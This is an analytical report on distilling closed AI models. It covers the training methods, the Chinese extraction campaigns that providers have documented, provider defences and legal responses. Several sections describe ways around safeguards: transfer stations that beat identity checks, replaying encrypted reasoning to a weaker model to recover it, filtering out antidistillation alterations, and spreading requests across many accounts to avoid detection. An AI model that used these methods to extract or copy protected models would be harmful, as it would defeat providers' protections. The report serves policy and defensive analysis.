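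Qian thinks the worry is largely psychological. Chinese models have been months behind on tests of general ability for the past year, but people who fear losing point to some other Chinese strength, such as electricity. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but almost two-thirds of what it uses goes to industry, and power cannot make up for missing chips. If people can always find another reason to worry, they will never think a lead is large enough to give any of it up.

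American officials have talked much as she describes. David Sacks said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump has opposed slowing down because America must keep its lead. By that reasoning, the government would also refuse to give up a month of a two-year lead.

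A lead could also be large enough to provoke an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect superpowers to attack a rival's AI projects rather than accept a large disadvantage. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression and make China more willing to cooperate on safety. These predictions probably can't both be right about a two-year lead that keeps growing. No country has yet had such a lead, so neither prediction has been tested.

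Toner's approach makes the question easier to answer because it deals with one ability at a time. For example, if a closed model finds a thousand flaws in the software that runs power stations, its lead is long enough when the owners can repair most of them before an attacker has an equivalent model. Repairs are a better test of whether closed weights help than a general lead over China, because they can be measured and a general lead has no such end point.

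### The facts in dispute

The critics of closed weights and both groups of defenders disagree about these questions of fact:

- How much of a closed model's ability can an outsider learn from its answers?
- Can providers detect and stop large-scale copying without driving away ordinary customers?
- How many months behind the best closed models would a state's own model be?
- Would that model have the dangerous abilities, or only do well on public tests?
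- Do state-linked attackers rely on closed models, open models or neither?
- How much does a surrogate help an attacker find weaknesses in the closed model?
- Can a state steal the weights, and would anyone notice?
- Does AI speed up AI research enough to turn a short lag into a large gap in ability?
- How much do defenders repair before an attacker has an equivalent model?

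## How much of a model can be learned from its answers

A student model can learn a lot from a closed model's answers, especially in mathematics and programming, where a worked solution shows how to solve similar problems. It learns much less from results given without the working, and it has to be a fairly good model already.

### Full probabilities and sampled text

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks a token at random according to those probabilities. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the paper that gave distillation its name, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained a student to match the teacher's whole list of probabilities. If the teacher gives option $i$ the score $z_i$, its probability is

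$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so unlikely options influence training more. This helps because much of what the teacher has learned lies in how its small probabilities compare with one another, as *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) explains.

The student computes its own probabilities $q_i$ at the same temperature. Training then adjusts its weights to reduce the loss

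$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A developer who knows the correct answers can add a second loss for getting those right. Hinton and his co-authors then multiply the first loss by $T^2$, because a higher temperature weakens its effect on the weights by about that factor.

An API usually returns only the text. Distillation in this strict sense is therefore impossible through an API, as Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* An outsider can only train the student to predict the token $w$ that the teacher actually wrote:

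$$L_{\text{sample}} = -\log q_w$$

Suppose the vocabulary has three words and the prompt is "The capital of Australia is".

| | Canberra | Sydney | banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Teacher at temperature 2 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Student A | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Student B | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.39 |

If the API returns only "Canberra", both students have a loss of 0.51, so the answer can't distinguish them. With the teacher's full probabilities at temperature 1, the loss is 0.59 for student A and 0.88 for student B. Student B's loss is higher because it gives "banana" a higher probability than "Sydney", although Sydney is the more plausible mistake.

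An outsider can recover the missing information by asking the same question many times. In 100 answers, "Sydney" should appear about nine times and "banana" about once, although there is a 37% chance that "banana" never appears. Estimating its 1% probability to within a tenth of its value would take about 10,000 answers.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the teacher picks its tokens at temperature 1, the sampled loss pushes the student's weights in the same direction on average as the full loss, but with random noise. An outsider using an API therefore has to collect more text, but the API doesn't hide any particular kind of knowledge. The outsider doesn't need to repeat each question thousands of times, since a long answer contains thousands of sampled tokens. When Javaheri and colleagues collected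 three or eight answers to each question instead of one, their student did slightly worse.

### Four uses of a teacher's answers

CNAS describes four ways to use a stronger model's answers to train another model. One is to have the stronger model write synthetic data, such as programming tasks with solutions, and train the other model to predict it. Good text on the internet is limited, and Lambert calls synthetic data arguably the most useful method researchers have for improving models day to day. A second way is to train on the stronger model's reasoning traces, which are especially valuable because they show how to reach an answer.

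A developer can also have the teacher clean existing data by finding duplicates and mistakes, including subtle errors of reasoning. The student then trains on a better selection of other material, without any of the teacher's writing. Lambert thinks most distillation is fairly benign processing of this kind.

The fourth use is grading during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A simple program can check a sum, but some tasks take a very capable model to judge. CNAS gives the example of converting a large program into another programming language with every feature intact. When DeepSeek trained R1, automatic grading worked well for short answers with a known solution but much less well for long, open-ended writing, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To judge helpfulness, DeepSeek had one of its own earlier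 models compare pairs of answers, and kept 66,000 pairs.

A closed model could do such grading better, and the student model might surpass it, since judging an answer is often easier than writing one. But the grades have to arrive as fast as the training needs them. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude for grading tasks, but Lambert doubts that the grades were used in a live training run, because the requests came through so many scattered accounts.

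### From imitating style to imitating reasoning

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion weights on as many as 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters at first judged these models about as good as ChatGPT. More careful tests showed that the models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but very little of its factual knowledge or problem-solving, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. They concluded that a developer would gain more from building a better base model, the general model that later training starts from.

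DeepSeek's experiments of January 2025 had a very different result. The company trained open models from Alibaba and Meta on 800,000 samples produced with R1, including its step-by-step reasoning. To test whether the R1 samples were necessary, DeepSeek also trained one of the same base models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on the first try.

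| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (easier competition mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

On AIME, distillation closed nearly four-fifths of the gap between reinforcement learning alone and R1. On the science questions it closed less than half, perhaps because they depend more on facts that the student never learned. The contrast was sharper for the smallest student, which has 1.5 billion weights. It solved 28.9% of the AIME problems, against 9.3% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, and earned a higher rating on programming contest problems, but it did clearly worse on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. So Gudibande and colleagues were partly right about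 knowledge, but a student can learn methods of reasoning and apply them to new problems.

Since 2023, base models had improved, and the training data had grown much larger and now showed the reasoning. CNAS cites an estimate that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens, about 40 times the most that Gudibande and colleagues used. DeepSeek also owned the teacher model, so it could read every reasoning trace in full and choose the best ones, which an outsider using a closed model usually can't do.

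The comparison with reinforcement learning also depends on how well the developer does the reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues tested a later model that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen base with a better training method and no teacher. It averaged 93.6% on three mathematics tests, against 91.4% for the model distilled from R1. However, these tests were easier than AIME, and cutting answers off at 2,048 tokens may have hurt the distilled model, since R1 used almost 8,800 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of recent competition questions.

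### Distillation followed by reinforcement learning

A serious developer would probably use both distillation and reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues trained small models with each method alone and with distillation followed by reinforcement learning, then tested them on three sets of mathematics problems. The teachers were Qwen models already trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers. The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

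| Student | Untrained | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |

Combining distillation with reinforcement learning gave the best result every time. Distillation added only about a point to what reinforcement learning achieved alone for the Qwen students, but more than six points for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, which started out much worse at mathematics.

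Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a solution that the student sometimes finds by itself, because it needs a success to reward. Distillation helps because its loss heavily penalises a student for giving almost no probability to something the teacher often writes, as student B does with "Sydney". Javaheri and colleagues measured how often a student solved a problem at least once in up to 128 tries, and found that distillation raised this more than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning then made the student more likely to succeed on the first try.

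### What the student has to supply

Results depend heavily on the base model. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B are the same size, but on the two harder tests Llama averaged about 21% after both kinds of training, while Qwen averaged 59% without either. A state with a weak base model would gain more by downloading a better one than by collecting answers to train the one it has.

The student's size can matter too. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports an experiment in which the teacher called a model several times for each problem and combined the results. A student with 1.7 billion weights still performed well below this teacher, even when training could change all of its weights, but one with 4 billion weights outperformed the teacher.

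The developer also needs chips, both to train the student on the teacher's text and to run reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning the student has to generate its own attempts, because the training corrects the student's own mistakes. Lambert says that generating these attempts takes most of the computing power and that another model's answers cannot replace them. R1-Zero, the version DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, went through 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Each attempt could run to tens of thousands of tokens.

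Finally, the developer has to choose the tasks, and a poor choice can waste the whole effort. Javaheri and colleagues taught their smallest Qwen student with different sets of questions and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. It scored 35.6% before this training, 47.4% after learning from the best set, and 35.0% after learning from another well-known set.

The teacher also has to suit the student. Lambert says researchers have seen many cases where a particular teacher's answers unexpectedly made the student worse. In one trial by Javaheri and colleagues, the score of a Qwen student with 7 billion weights fell from 70.0% to 54.4% after it learned from a newer Qwen model twice its size, although the limit on answer length may explain part of the drop. A developer needs skilled researchers to find out which data help, and buying a model's answers does not provide that skill.

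### How much hiding the reasoning withholds

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much Llama-3.2-3B could learn from the reasoning summaries that three closed models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) return. Llama scored 3.4% on GSM8K after training on questions and final answers, but between 52% and 55% after training on the summaries.

Part of that jump probably came from the student learning how to present an answer, rather than from new ability. The untrained student scored under 1%, but Javaheri and colleagues measured the same model at 0.8% in one set-up and 21.1% in another. The gain was much smaller on harder competition problems, where training on final answers alone brought the student to 11% and training on the closed models' reasoning brought it to between 12% and 16%.

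*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine ways a provider could alter its model's answers before sending them. These included rewording the answers, deliberately making as many as 30% of them wrong, cutting them short, and removing the reasoning. The teacher was a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. The student, an older Qwen model half that size, was trained on the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts.

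Only removing the reasoning made a large difference. The student's score on MATH-500 fell to 31.4%, compared with 67.8% when the provider altered nothing. The student's programming did not get worse, perhaps because a finished program already contains the steps of the solution. But without its reasoning, the teacher's own score on the mathematics test fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, so customers would have received much worse answers.

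Jiang concludes that the other defences barely work, but the experiment is poor evidence for that. The student had scored 68.4% in mathematics before it saw any of the teacher's answers. Training on unaltered answers didn't measurably improve that score and made the student slightly worse at programming, so there was no gain for a defence to prevent. The fall to 31.4% is more informative, because it shows that training on bare answers can damage a student that already reasons well.

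Allouah and colleagues examined another defence, which rewrites the teacher model's reasoning before the customer sees it. Its developers reported that it cut a student model's score from 57.7% to 8.6% without reducing the teacher's accuracy. But in the developers' published training data, the rewriting had shortened the typical trace from 240 words to two. The defence worked by removing the explanation, which customers would lose too.

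### When a defence fails later in training

Researchers usually test a student model right after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues argue that this makes defences look better than they are, because a real attacker would go on to train the student with reinforcement learning. They tested this on antidistillation sampling, which changes the teacher's choice of words to make its answers worse training material.

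The defence initially lowered the smallest Qwen student's average score, from 38.0% after learning from normal answers to 34.9% with a weak version of the defence and 30.7% with a stronger one. After reinforcement learning, all three versions of the student scored about 41%. A student that had never seen the teacher's answers reached 40.3% through reinforcement learning alone, so distillation had added almost nothing to the final score. This test therefore does not show that an attacker can recover stolen ability after a defence has damaged it.

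Llama-3.2-3B is a fairer test because it did gain from the teacher, and the defence worked. After reinforcement learning, the student averaged 27.9% if it had learned from normal answers, 24.3% if it had not learned from the teacher at all, and 22.3% if it had learned from answers protected by the weak defence. But even the weak defence made the teacher about 10% less accurate, which few paying customers would accept.

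The evidence against summaries as a safeguard is stronger. Javaheri and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B either on a teacher's full reasoning or on an approximation reconstructed from summaries. Right after distillation, the student trained on reconstructed reasoning scored clearly lower. After reinforcement learning, both students averaged between 21% and 22% on the two harder tests, compared with 16% for a student without a teacher. The full reasoning still gave better results on GSM8K, and a small gap appeared on the harder tests after a second round of training.

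The researchers got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers, so a summary seems to contain most of what a small student needs to improve. Even the best of these students failed about three-quarters of the harder problems, though, so they were still far from copying the closed model.

All the students that went through both stages had 3 billion weights or fewer, and all the tests were in mathematics. Javaheri and colleagues think that larger models would also learn from summaries, and that summaries would also work for long programming tasks, where the model produces many intermediate results. That is plausible, but nobody has published a comparable experiment with a model as large as the leading ones. An attacker with a large base model might gain more, because the model could follow more of the teacher's reasoning, or less, because reinforcement learning alone would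 already have taught the model most of the same things.

### Copying behaviour is different from recovering weights

None of these students has its teacher's weights. The Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 still has Llama's structure and size, and it learned from R1 only through the samples DeepSeek chose. An outsider who distils a closed model gets a different model that behaves similarly on the kinds of tasks in the training data. It may lack abilities that the training data didn't cover and may have different weaknesses.

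Researchers have recovered a small part of a model's weights through an API. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. This layer turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. They recovered it up to a mathematical transformation, so they knew how its numbers related to one another but not their exact original values.

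The result also showed that ada uses 1,024 numbers for its internal state and babbage uses 2,048. Carlini and colleagues also worked out how many the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo uses, and estimated that extracting its final layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI had kept these details secret, and a competitor might have found them useful.

But the final layer is useless without the many layers before it, which do nearly all of the computation, so nobody could run ada or GPT-3.5 Turbo with what Carlini and colleagues obtained. The attack also relied on probability data that the APIs returned with the text. After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder. Jiang considers distillation the more practical threat because it works with ordinary training tools and requires no knowledge of how the closed model is built.

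## Whether providers can detect and stop extraction campaigns

Providers have caught several very large extraction campaigns, and since the autumn of 2026 they have made their models' hidden reasoning much harder to get. They have less control over ordinary answers, which an outsider can collect through thousands of accounts or buy from other customers. Companies ran nearly all the campaigns that providers have described, and a state might take more care to avoid detection.

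### The campaigns on record

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and about 150,000, or less than 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

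By Anthropic's account, the three companies were careless. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to particular researchers. The metadata on Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans. Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was still monitoring MiniMax, which moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

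The figures for Alibaba are larger and harder to interpret. According to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026, or about 640,000 a day, to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who used almost 25,000 accounts. ChinaTalk gives a figure of 151 million that dates from September, but doesn't say what period it covers. It may include the earlier 28.8 million, so adding the two could count some exchanges twice.

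OpenAI's best-documented case is much smaller and involved only hidden reasoning. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests designed to extract that reasoning, and OpenAI stopped the campaign by 28 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI linked the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but was not sure that everyone involved was working together. It later found similar activity from 15,000 users, according to Хакер's *В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI* (2026).

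In September, Anthropic accused Moonshot of passing almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought that Moonshot's model, Kimi, was answering them. Each account sent an average of fewer than six requests a day, fewer than many honest customers send. Moonshot had denied in July that it made Kimi K3 by distillation.

All these counts come from the providers alone. SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified them and that they cover different periods. The counts could be too high if a provider mistook a reseller's ordinary customers for distillers, or too low because a provider can only count the campaigns it finds.

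### How much data the campaigns collected

Nathan Lambert estimated in Interconnects that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. CNAS compares this with the roughly 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used to fine-tune R1. The table applies Lambert's assumption to each company separately.

| Company | Exchanges | Tokens | Compared with R1's fine-tuning data |
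|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 times |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | 20 to 51 times |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 288 to 720 billion | 45 to 113 times |
| Alibaba, September figure | 151 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion | 236 to 590 times |

CNAS says that even split among the three companies named in February, the tokens would exceed R1's data "by orders of magnitude". That is wrong for DeepSeek, whose share is smaller than R1's data, and exaggerated for Moonshot. DeepSeek's actual share may be even smaller, because it used Claude partly for grading, which probably takes fewer tokens than a long programming session.

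Lambert expected DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude to have a negligible effect on its next model. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that DeepSeek's models are still among China's most powerful. DeepSeek may have taken more from OpenAI, which has also accused it of extraction, or through Claude accounts that Anthropic never found. But the published numbers give little reason to think that DeepSeek depends on copying Claude.

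MiniMax is a better example. Lambert's institute fine-tuned its Olmo 3 model on 20 billion tokens, and he thinks ten times that would be reasonable, so MiniMax collected about as much data as a developer could use.

### The joint advisory and China's denial

In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*). The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. Their totals are less specific than the providers' counts and don't confirm them.

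The agencies' account of DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. They list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, as Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* recounts. Of the twelve, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a model listed as "GPT-4 Mini" existed when R1 came out. Claude 3.7 followed in February 2025, Grok 4 in July and GPT-5 in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September, after the period the agencies describe.

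The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek updated both models during 2025. If so, most of the list gives no information about the original R1, the model that alarmed US officials.

The list for Moonshot has oddities too. It includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model. The agencies also say that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released only weeks after Anthropic launched Fable 5. Moonshot had enough time to add examples from Fable 5 late in training, but K3 must have got most of its ability elsewhere.

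China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the allegations were groundless. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) quote the ministry as calling distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry has a point about the technique. Sokhansanj notes Elon Musk's testimony that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distil one another. But the ministry's defence does not explain why a company would need thousands of fraudulent accounts.

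### How transfer stations defeat identity checks

An identity check verifies the person who opens an account. A transfer station gets accounts that have already passed the check, then sends its customers' requests through them. The provider sees an account holder in a permitted country with a valid payment method, but not the person who wrote the request. The requests also pass the location check because they arrive through servers outside China, often in Hong Kong or Singapore.

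Transfer stations also serve ordinary customers who want help with programming or translation. Their requests go through the same accounts as the distiller's, so the accounts' overall activity looks normal. Banning an account does little damage because the operator replaces it. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once, and CNAS reports that an operator lists a "ban cost" among its normal business expenses.

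The transfer station can't hide the request, because the model has to process it. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. One such prompt is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is building a training set. The Frontier Model Forum warns that every common method of collecting a model's reasoning also has innocent uses, so a provider usually has to judge the pattern of requests as a whole.

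No single party sees the whole pattern if the distiller spreads its requests widely:

| Party | What it can see | What it misses or withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Requests to its own API, with the account, network address and pattern of use | Requests that reach the model through a cloud company, and requests to rival models |
| Cloud company hosting the model | The same details for its own customers | The rest of the campaign; it may also have promised not to show customers' requests to the developer |
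| Legitimate routing service, which offers many companies' models through one API | The customer's account and requests | It can replace the customer's details with its own, and has no duty to reveal them |
| Transfer station | Often the customer's identity and requests | It makes its money by hiding them |

Providers can fill some of these gaps by sharing signs of an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI both do so, but American companies worry that cooperating with competitors could break antitrust law. They also worry that sharing customer data could break the Stored Communications Act, which protects users' messages. CNAS proposes that companies exchange hashes, which are short codes computed from suspicious prompts. Two providers could then learn that they had received the same prompt without showing each other the text. If the attacker rewords the prompt, the hashes no longer match, so the system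 would also need to recognise near copies.

### Protecting hidden reasoning

Hiding a model's reasoning from customers was not enough to protect it. In long conversations, some APIs send the customer's program an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the program returns with the next request so that the provider doesn't have to store it. In August 2026, researchers showed that they could give one model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same provider, which wrote it out in plain text. This worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google until the researchers told the companies. Anthropic says Moonshot had used a similar method on Claude, replaying saved reasoning in new conversations.

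In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* "early evidence" that new defences had reduced the data that distillers were getting by about 90 to 99%. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes how these defences work. Older Claude models can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones, and for one recent model, only the organisation that made a request can use the resulting reasoning. Two classifiers screen for attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic also links suspicious accounts to one another, and has sometimes banned them within two hours of a campaign starting.

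These defences cost Anthropic revenue and can cost its customers money. The company says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive. It puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1%, so an honest customer would rarely pay for a blocked request.

Anthropic told reporters that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens", according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. That figure leaves out ordinary answers and finished code. Anthropic also can't count tokens taken by distillers it hasn't noticed, and some of the distillers it blocked may have moved to another provider.

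OpenAI tested its defences with simulated attacks, using six attacker models that adapted to the system's responses. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, it reported that attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

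This change greatly increases the number of requests a distiller needs. If a distiller wants 800,000 reasoning traces, the number of samples DeepSeek used to train its small models from R1, it needs about 1.5 million requests at a success rate of 54%. At 0.2% it needs 400 million, more than twice the largest figure on record for any campaign. But the 0.2% is an average over the attacks OpenAI tried, and a distiller who finds a new trick could do much better. ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic expects "attackers will find ways around these safeguards".

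Even if a provider hid its model's reasoning perfectly, distillers would still get useful data. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on programming and defensive security tasks. One learned from the teacher model's exact reasoning and the other from what a normal user sees, including summaries of the reasoning. After the initial training, the first usually did better on cybersecurity tests. After reinforcement learning, it did better only when both students could use the most computing power that OpenAI tested. With less, the second student did better.

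### Altering the answers

The US agencies also advise companies to subtly change the answers they give to customers they suspect of distillation, so that the answers make worse training data. A wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it, whereas a banned customer would at least know that something had gone wrong.

The defence that Javaheri and colleagues tested comes from *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) and uses a small test model to predict which words will damage a student's training. In a talk, one of the method's developers said it cut a student's accuracy from 62% to about 45% while the teacher still got 80% of the problems right. The altered reasoning mostly made sense but sometimes had strange additions, such as computer code in a problem about schoolchildren's money. The speaker expected that an attacker could write filters to get round the method.

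In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested a simple filter of this kind. They collected protected answers to 5,231 school mathematics problems and deleted the repetitive passages that the defence tends to produce. The student model then learned significantly more, and the filtering required no further requests to the teacher model.

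Most earlier tests assumed that the attacker asks each question once and trains on whatever answer it gets. Libon and colleagues want anyone who claims a defence works to specify how many requests the attacker can make, how many different questions it has, and what the API lets it do. For example, some APIs let users write the beginning of the model's answer, and a defence that works without this feature may fail with it. Anthropic removed the feature starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

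An attacker can also choose which answers to learn from. Allouah and colleagues found that defences look much weaker against a student model that gives more weight to the most useful examples. The US agencies say Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers they collect to detect countermeasures.

### Data that providers cannot easily withhold

A distiller can buy records of other people's conversations with a model instead of sending its own requests. Some transfer stations sell their customers' conversations as training data, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought logs of conversations held through legitimate accounts. Real people asked those questions for their own purposes, so the provider has no unusual pattern to detect. The buyer can't choose the questions,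 so the data is less useful for teaching a particular skill, but a large enough collection of programming sessions probably covers most of what programmers need.

Providers also have trouble hiding what an agent does. When Claude edits a file or runs a test for a customer, the action usually runs on the customer's computer, so the instruction has to be visible. ChinaTalk notes that a developer can train a model on these actions and the resulting code, then improve it by reinforcement learning, because a program can check whether code passes its tests. MiniMax and Alibaba both concentrated on this sort of work. The new defences therefore protect programming ability least, and that ability also helps a model break into computers.

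Lambert thinks fully preventing distillation is "almost impossible" while companies sell access to their best models through an API. Companies could sell only finished products instead, which would give them more control over what users see. He doubts any leading company will, because customers want to build their own products on the models.

### The legal response

In an April 2026 memorandum, NSTM-4, the White House promised to share information with American companies and to look for ways to punish foreign distillers. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would have the State Department publish a list of distillers and would authorise sanctions that freeze their assets. It was still a proposal when Sokhansanj wrote about it in July.

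Putting a Chinese company on the Entity List, the main US export blacklist, might not stop it from using an American model. The Commerce Department doesn't currently treat API access as an export it can control, according to CNAS. A second bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department that power.

Sokhansanj explains that existing intellectual property law fits distillation poorly. Copyright requires a human author, which most model outputs lack. Distillation doesn't by itself copy a patented method. Trade-secret law protects information that its owner tries to keep secret, but anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers.

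Sokhansanj acknowledged that the case would be different if distillers obtained full hidden reasoning, but in July saw no evidence that they had. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot, if accurate, is such evidence. A trade-secret claim over recovered reasoning now looks more plausible, but a claim over ordinary answers is no stronger than before.

Computer-fraud law may be more useful. Breaking a provider's terms of service is generally not a crime in the United States, but using false accounts to get back in after a ban might be. But the people responsible are hard to reach. When Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models, the defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

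### Whether a state would be deterred

Sanctions could hurt a company like Alibaba, which has foreign customers, investors and banks. A company may also want to sell its model abroad without a reputation for theft. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical defences alone probably won't change companies' incentives, even if they make distillation much more expensive or the copies much worse.

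An intelligence service has less to lose than a company. Its officers don't expect their own government to hand them over for trial, and it has no export market to protect. North Korea is already under such heavy sanctions that one more would hardly matter. Output on the scale of MiniMax's campaign would cost only about $6.5 million to $16 million at Fable 5's launch price. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) treats the decision to acquire a capability as a comparison between its value and the cost of acquiring it. A state that wants a capability for war or espionage may value it far above what any company could earn from it.

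A state's campaign could also be smaller and harder to notice. A company selling a general-purpose model needs data on many subjects, whereas an intelligence service may want only one skill. If the service collected 800,000 answers through 25,000 accounts, each account would send only 32 requests. It would probably also avoid mistakes like DeepSeek's shared payment methods. Providers' success in identifying companies is therefore weak evidence that they would catch an intelligence service.

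China could more easily use its legal power over Chinese companies to demand a transfer station's logs, or a model that a developer has already trained on American answers. Neither demand would give Anthropic or OpenAI anything new to detect. The US government could still make this harder by deterring companies from collecting the data, but the Chinese commerce ministry has promised "resolute countermeasures" if it tries.

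A state might be put off by the record its requests leave. They show the provider which skills the state wants, and the provider may pass that information to American intelligence. An intelligence service that feared exposure would have good reason to buy logs or use an open-weight model instead. Technical barriers work whether or not the sender fears exposure. A classifier that blocks an attempt to extract hidden reasoning works just as well on a spy as on a company.

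## How far behind a state's own model would be

Most measurements in 2026 put China's best models four to eight months behind the best public American ones. The true gap is probably larger, because American companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them. A state with no leading developer of its own is limited to the best model it can download, which is usually Chinese.

### Backward and forward gaps

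"Six months behind" can mean that the leader reached the rival's present level six months ago (the backward gap) or that the rival needs six more months to reach the leader's present level (the forward gap). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that people usually quote the backward gap because the forward gap requires a forecast.

The backward gap is how long ago the leader had the rival's current ability, and the forward gap is how long the rival will take to reach the leader's current ability. The two are equal as long as both sides improve at the same steady pace. If each gains one point of ability a month and the rival is six points behind, both gaps are six months. If the leader then suddenly releases a model that is six points better, the backward gap is still six months, but the forward gap grows to twelve. A power company preparing for attackers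 with the leader's newest model should plan around the forward gap.

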